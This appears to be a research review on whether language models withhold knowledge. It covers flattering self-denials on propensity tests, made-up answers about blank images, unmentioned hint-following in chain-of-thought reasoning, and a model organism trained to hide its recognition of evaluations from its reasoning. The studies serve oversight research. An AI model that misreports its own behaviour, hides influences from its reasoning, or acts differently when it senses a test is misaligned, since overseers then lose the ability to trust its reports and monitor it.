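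People who can't recall a word often say it is on the tip of their tongue, and they are often right. Xia and colleagues let the models give this answer or answer that they did not know the word. The models' tip-of-the-tongue claims did not distinguish words they could recognise from words they could not. The odds ratio was 1.06, where 1 means no relationship, with a 95% interval from 0.75 to 1.50. Even at the top of that range, a model that made the claim for 50% of the words it couldn't recognise would make it for only 60% of those it could.

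Across 14 models, the number of claims ranged from 4 for Gemma-3-27B to 1,468 for Mistral-7B, while the number of words that a model recognised but could not produce ranged only from 132 to 521. The number of claims depended heavily on who had trained the model, and models of different sizes from the same family had similar habits. When a language model says "I don't know", this is therefore poor evidence that it lacks the knowledge, and even if the statement is false, it is poor evidence that the model is concealing something.

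Signals computed from the models distinguished failures from successes better than the models' stated confidence did. But a probe on a model's hidden states predicted its failures less well than the average failure rate of the other five models on the same word did. The probe may mostly have picked up which words are hard.

The first-letter test supports the view that the model has the word, although the letter also narrows the search. It also shows that access to the word depends on the prompt. Nothing in the study suggests a policy of withholding. To find one, a researcher would have to start with words that a model normally produces, give it a reason not to name them, and check whether it begins to fail on those words while still recognising them.

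### A lower cost of candour

Survey researchers have a similar problem with embarrassing questions, and one solution is to make the answers deniable. In a list experiment, people say only how many statements on a list are true of them. Half of them see four harmless statements, and the other half see the same four plus a sensitive one. If the two averages are 1.9 and 2.3, about 40% of the second group must have counted the sensitive statement, although no individual has admitted to it.

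In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tried this and similar methods on language models as part of a larger test of whether models know how they behave. They measured 12 models on nine evaluations. One recorded how often a model gave up a correct answer for each exam subject when the user disagreed. The models then predicted their own rates, and the researchers correlated the predictions with the measurements.

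| What the prediction came from | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
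| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The models' answers about themselves also matched their own behaviour only slightly better than other models' behaviour (0.27 against 0.25). The models seem to have described AI assistants in general, in the first person.

Models gave more flattering answers when asked about themselves. On evaluations of harmful behaviour, they predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. On PropensityBench, which tests whether models misuse tools under pressure, they gave the same denial about themselves in every situation. Their answers about agents in general varied, and had a correlation of 0.26 with their own behaviour. If the denials came from reluctance to admit something, deniability should have helped.

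Making it easier for models to admit to a behaviour helped very little. The list experiment was large enough to detect an effect, but it recovered no admissions where direct questions had failed. Models still made denials when promised anonymity. With randomised response, in which chance decides whether a reply is truthful or fixed in advance, one model's answers correlated at 0.47 with how often it gave in to users. That correlation came from how often the model chose the deniable answer, not from graded admissions. Asking in slang and adding that models do this all the time also gave a correlation of 0.47 for Llama 4 Maverick on PropensityBench, but the same wording produced only denial or noise in the other models tested.

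Plainer questions could make the denials worse. When the prompt explained that a behaviour meant picking a wrong answer to get more points, one Gemini model's average prediction of how often it would do this fell from 75% to zero, and a DeepSeek model's fell from 44% to 8%.

The denials look like a policy, or at least a strong habit, of describing oneself favourably. But the evidence doesn't show that there was self-knowledge to withhold, because no method in the main comparison brought out substantial knowledge specific to the model. On PropensityBench, asking in the first person suppressed a forecast that would have applied to almost any assistant. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that their changes to the incentives cannot fully separate ignorance from misreporting. To show that a model withholds self-knowledge, researchers would need to find a form of question for which its answers predict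 its behaviour better than other models' answers do, and then show that its answers to the direct question lack that advantage.

### A picture with nothing in it

Sometimes a researcher can remove the evidence needed to answer a question and see whether the model reports that it is missing. Hong and Quan did this in *To See or To Please* (2026) with nine open models that accept images. They asked each model 1,000 questions about photographs, then repeated the questions with every photograph replaced by a black rectangle. In every model, a probe distinguished the black image from the real one with at least 0.99 accuracy. Yet the rate of made-up answers about the black image ranged from 1.1% for Qwen3-VL-32B to 99.4% for Molmo2-4B.

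The probe result is unsurprising, because a black rectangle differs from a photograph in almost every way and a classifier should be able to separate them. Hong and Quan do not claim that the models use this difference when they answer.

Their second measure is closer to what a model might say. For each question, they checked how much more probable sentences such as "The image is completely black" became when the image was black. They required the probability to rise by a factor of about 4.5 per token. Molmo2-4B missed this threshold on 43% of the questions, although the probe had separated its states almost perfectly. On those questions, the information may never have come close to affecting the output.

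Hong and Quan also measured how much the black image changed the probabilities of the words in the answer. Across all nine models, the model passed both tests but still made up an answer in 28.1% of cases. In 47.8%, it passed both tests and either refused or pointed out that the image was black. In the rest, it failed one of the tests.

In earlier versions of the study, the first figure was 75.9%. Those versions judged that a model was making things up if its own reply was more probable than a fixed sentence admitting the problem. A model's own most likely reply is nearly always more probable, and was in 6,827 of 6,828 cases. As a result, the earlier versions counted 4,299 replies that refused or said the image was black as evidence that the model was hiding the problem. The corrected version classifies replies by what they say.

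Even the corrected 28.1% does not show withholding. The questions were about what was in the picture, so a made-up number of dogs is false but does not answer whether the image is black. Some questions can also be answered plausibly without a picture. Access to the information that an image is blank varies between models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B made up answers to 46% of the questions but often pointed out the problem on others, so it can say that an image is blank. Pixtral-12B acknowledged the problem in only 2 of 1,000 replies. Asking Pixtral directly whether each picture is blank would show whether it can use the information at all.

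A habit of answering seems the most likely explanation where the model has access. Hong and Quan suspect that post-training explains why the newer Qwen3-VL models almost always refuse, though other things also changed between the generations. They also tried to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B to stop making things up, using cases that the faulty earlier rule had selected. The rate at which it made things up on black images instead rose from 45.8% to 99.7%, so training can unintentionally make this habit much stronger.

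### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

People often describe a model as hiding something when it follows a hint without saying so. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that cues planted in a prompt could change a model's answer without appearing in its explanation. Two years later, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 also left out many of the hints they followed.

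Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each model, they chose 60 difficult science questions that it could usually answer. They then added a wrong answer to the text around the question, labelled as the answer. Their main measure is

$$\Delta = \text{share of questions with unacknowledged following} - \text{baseline},$$

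where the baseline is how often the model picks that wrong answer without a hint. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer on 24 of 60 questions and does not mention the hint in 15 of those cases. If it gives the same wrong answers to 3 of the 60 questions without hints, $\Delta$ is 0.25 − 0.05, or 0.20.

All eleven models followed these simple hints more often than the baseline, with $\Delta$ ranging from 0.03 for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120B to 0.38 for GPT-5.5. The models that followed hints most often were not the ones that most often failed to mention them, so how openly a model reports hints cannot be inferred from how often it follows them.

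Dhoot and colleagues also gave the models hints that they had to decode, for example by working out a sum. The rate at which models followed a hint without mentioning it then dropped close to the baseline for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of these hints, but almost always mentioned them. Scott Emmons and colleagues had predicted this result in 2025, because a model that has to decode a hint in writing can't easily leave it out. But the models also tended to write out hints that they could have decoded silently, which would be unlikely if they had a general policy of hiding them.

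A model that doesn't mention a hint has the hint in its prompt, but it may not have the information that the hint changed its answer. If it doesn't, it can't be withholding that information. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that a hint acts as a slight bias that builds up over many sentences, in which case no single step would involve a decision to follow the hint. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people, too, often cannot report what influenced their choices and offer a plausible reason instead.

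Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that an omission may also just be an incomplete explanation. They sampled many replies to the same question and counted how often at least one mentioned the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, at least one of 16 replies from Gemma-3-4B mentioned it about 90% of the time. This is good evidence that the model had access to the hint, because the prompt stayed the same. But it doesn't mean that the model usually mentions the hint. If each reply independently has a 13% chance of mentioning it, the chance of at least one mention in 16 replies is $1 - 0.87^{16}$, or 89%. Sampling more replies made almost no difference when the hint was in metadata or consisted of black squares beside an option.

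In the cases Young collected, it is easier to establish that the model had access to the hint, because its reasoning often mentioned a hint that its answer left out. This happened in 39% of cases when the hint was a professor's opinion, in 63% when it was improperly obtained information such as a leaked answer key, and in 72%, the highest rate, when it was an answer the model had supposedly given earlier. A tendency to hide what looks bad might explain the difference between the first two rates but not the third, since being consistent with an earlier answer doesn't look bad. None of gpt-oss-120b's 819 answers mentioned a hint of any kind, which looks more like a fixed style of answering than a judgment about each hint.

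Training can produce such a style without rewarding concealment. In an experiment with hinted arithmetic problems, *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning made a model follow wrong hints much more often, but the model still rarely mentioned them. Dhoot and colleagues found a related change during OLMo-3's training. After learning to imitate example dialogues, the model often worked out the right answer, noticed that the hint disagreed, and said it was giving in. After later preference training, it gave in less often, but when it did, it tended to construct an argument for the hinted answer and present it as its own. OLMo-3 is only one model family, so other training recipes may have different effects.

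Unlike these experiments, *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked models why they had answered as they did. The researchers planted a thought at the start of a model's reasoning, telling it to leave an obvious item off a list, such as Einstein from the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Some of these thoughts gave a mild reason, for example that pseudoscientists had misused Einstein's name, and others gave an extreme one, that the model hated humans. The researchers then asked the model, "Why didn't you mention Einstein in your list?"

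| Model | Lists that still had the item (mild / extreme) | Replies that disclosed the planted reason (mild / extreme) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 7.1% / 8.1% | 70.9% / 17.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.6% / 26.4% | 35.3% / 5.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.9% / 7.8% | 14.2% / 1.0% |

The rates for DeepSeek-R1 probably understate its openness, because the follow-up question seems to have come after every list, including those that mentioned Einstein. At most 56% of its replies to mild thoughts could therefore have explained a real omission, and the disclosure rate among those may have been about 63%.

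The comparison within Qwen3-235B is the best evidence of a policy in any of these hint experiments. The two kinds of planted thought appeared in the same place and affected the model's lists almost equally, but the model disclosed the mild reason four times as often as the hateful one. It could evidently report a planted thought when asked, and how often it did so depended on what the thought said. An innocent explanation is still possible, because a hateful sentence in capital letters is so unlike the model's usual reasoning that the model may not treat it as its own reason. A reply counted as disclosure only if the model accepted the reason as its own.

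A better comparison would use two equally strange planted reasons, only one of which would reflect badly on the model. The researcher could also tell the model that another program had inserted some of the thoughts, so that repeating an unflattering one would not count against it. If the model then began disclosing the unflattering reason as often as the harmless one, while both still changed the lists equally often, that would be strong evidence that it had a policy of withholding unflattering reasons.

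### Tests that the model does not mention

Models can also recognise that they are taking a safety test without saying so, which would make a good result less reassuring. Developers usually look for this recognition by having another model search the written reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like an evaluation". The UK AI Security Institute did this for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and also asked the models about each interaction afterwards. Opus 4.6 reported recognising a test more often than Opus 4.5 when asked (45.5% compared with 12.5%), but mentioned it less often unprompted (2.3% compared with 11.0%).

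The increase in recognition doesn't establish that Opus 4.6 noticed more tests and kept quiet about them. A model may not have considered that the interaction might be a test until someone asked. The two recognition rates also don't measure false alarms. If Opus 4.6 also calls many ordinary conversations tests, part of the increase comes from a looser standard for calling something a test.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, built a model whose answers show when it recognizes an evaluation, so researchers don't need to ask it. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents about X100, a family of models that add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it to stop writing about evaluation in its reasoning. Unlike most models built to conceal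 something, this one conceals information that changes from one prompt to the next.

When the prompt identified the model as an X100, the model added the sign to nearly all its answers on two sets of exam questions, to 5% on a set of harmful requests and to 15% in ordinary user conversations. When the prompt also stated that this was an evaluation, the rate on the harmful requests rose to 94%. When it stated that this was not an evaluation, the rate fell below 1% on every set in that comparison, including the exam questions. The model's use of the sign therefore depends on what the prompt states about evaluation, not just on the format of the questions. When the model used tools, the rate stayed low even if the prompt announced an evaluation, so the sign works less well there.

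Donnelly and colleagues then tested whether tools built on the original Qwen model could predict the sign from hidden states before it appeared. Over four sets of prompts, the best probe had a median AUC of 0.66. A more elaborate method related to the logit lens reached 0.72, and a language model trained to answer questions about activations reached 0.63. The higher scores on one set of reasoning problems are suspect, because the first word of the prompt alone predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.97. A probe's failure to find recognition in an ordinary model is therefore weak evidence that the model has not recognised a test.

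The trained model's sign shows that information about being evaluated can control its output, and the training record shows why its reasoning rarely mentions that information. This case nearly meets all three conditions for withholding, but anyone who knows the code can read the sign as a report. Claude Opus 4.6's answers after the test are evidence that it can recognise some tests when asked, but not that it had recognised the test while taking it or that a policy kept it from saying so. A shorter style of reasoning could also have reduced the number of remarks.

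To separate these explanations, a researcher could copy a conversation just before the model replies and add a different instruction to each copy. One would invite the model to mention in its reasoning anything unusual about the situation, without naming tests. The other would ask directly whether this is a test. The researcher would also add both instructions to ordinary conversations to measure false alarms. If the open invitation revealed most of the recognition that the direct question did, the model probably needed only a reason to mention it. If only the direct question worked, the model may not have been thinking about tests until it was asked. To show that the model withholds as a policy, the researcher would need to make a further change, such as telling the model that developers will or will not penalise remarks about testing. The rate of spontaneous remarks would have to shift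 with this change while $d'$ on the direct question stayed the same.
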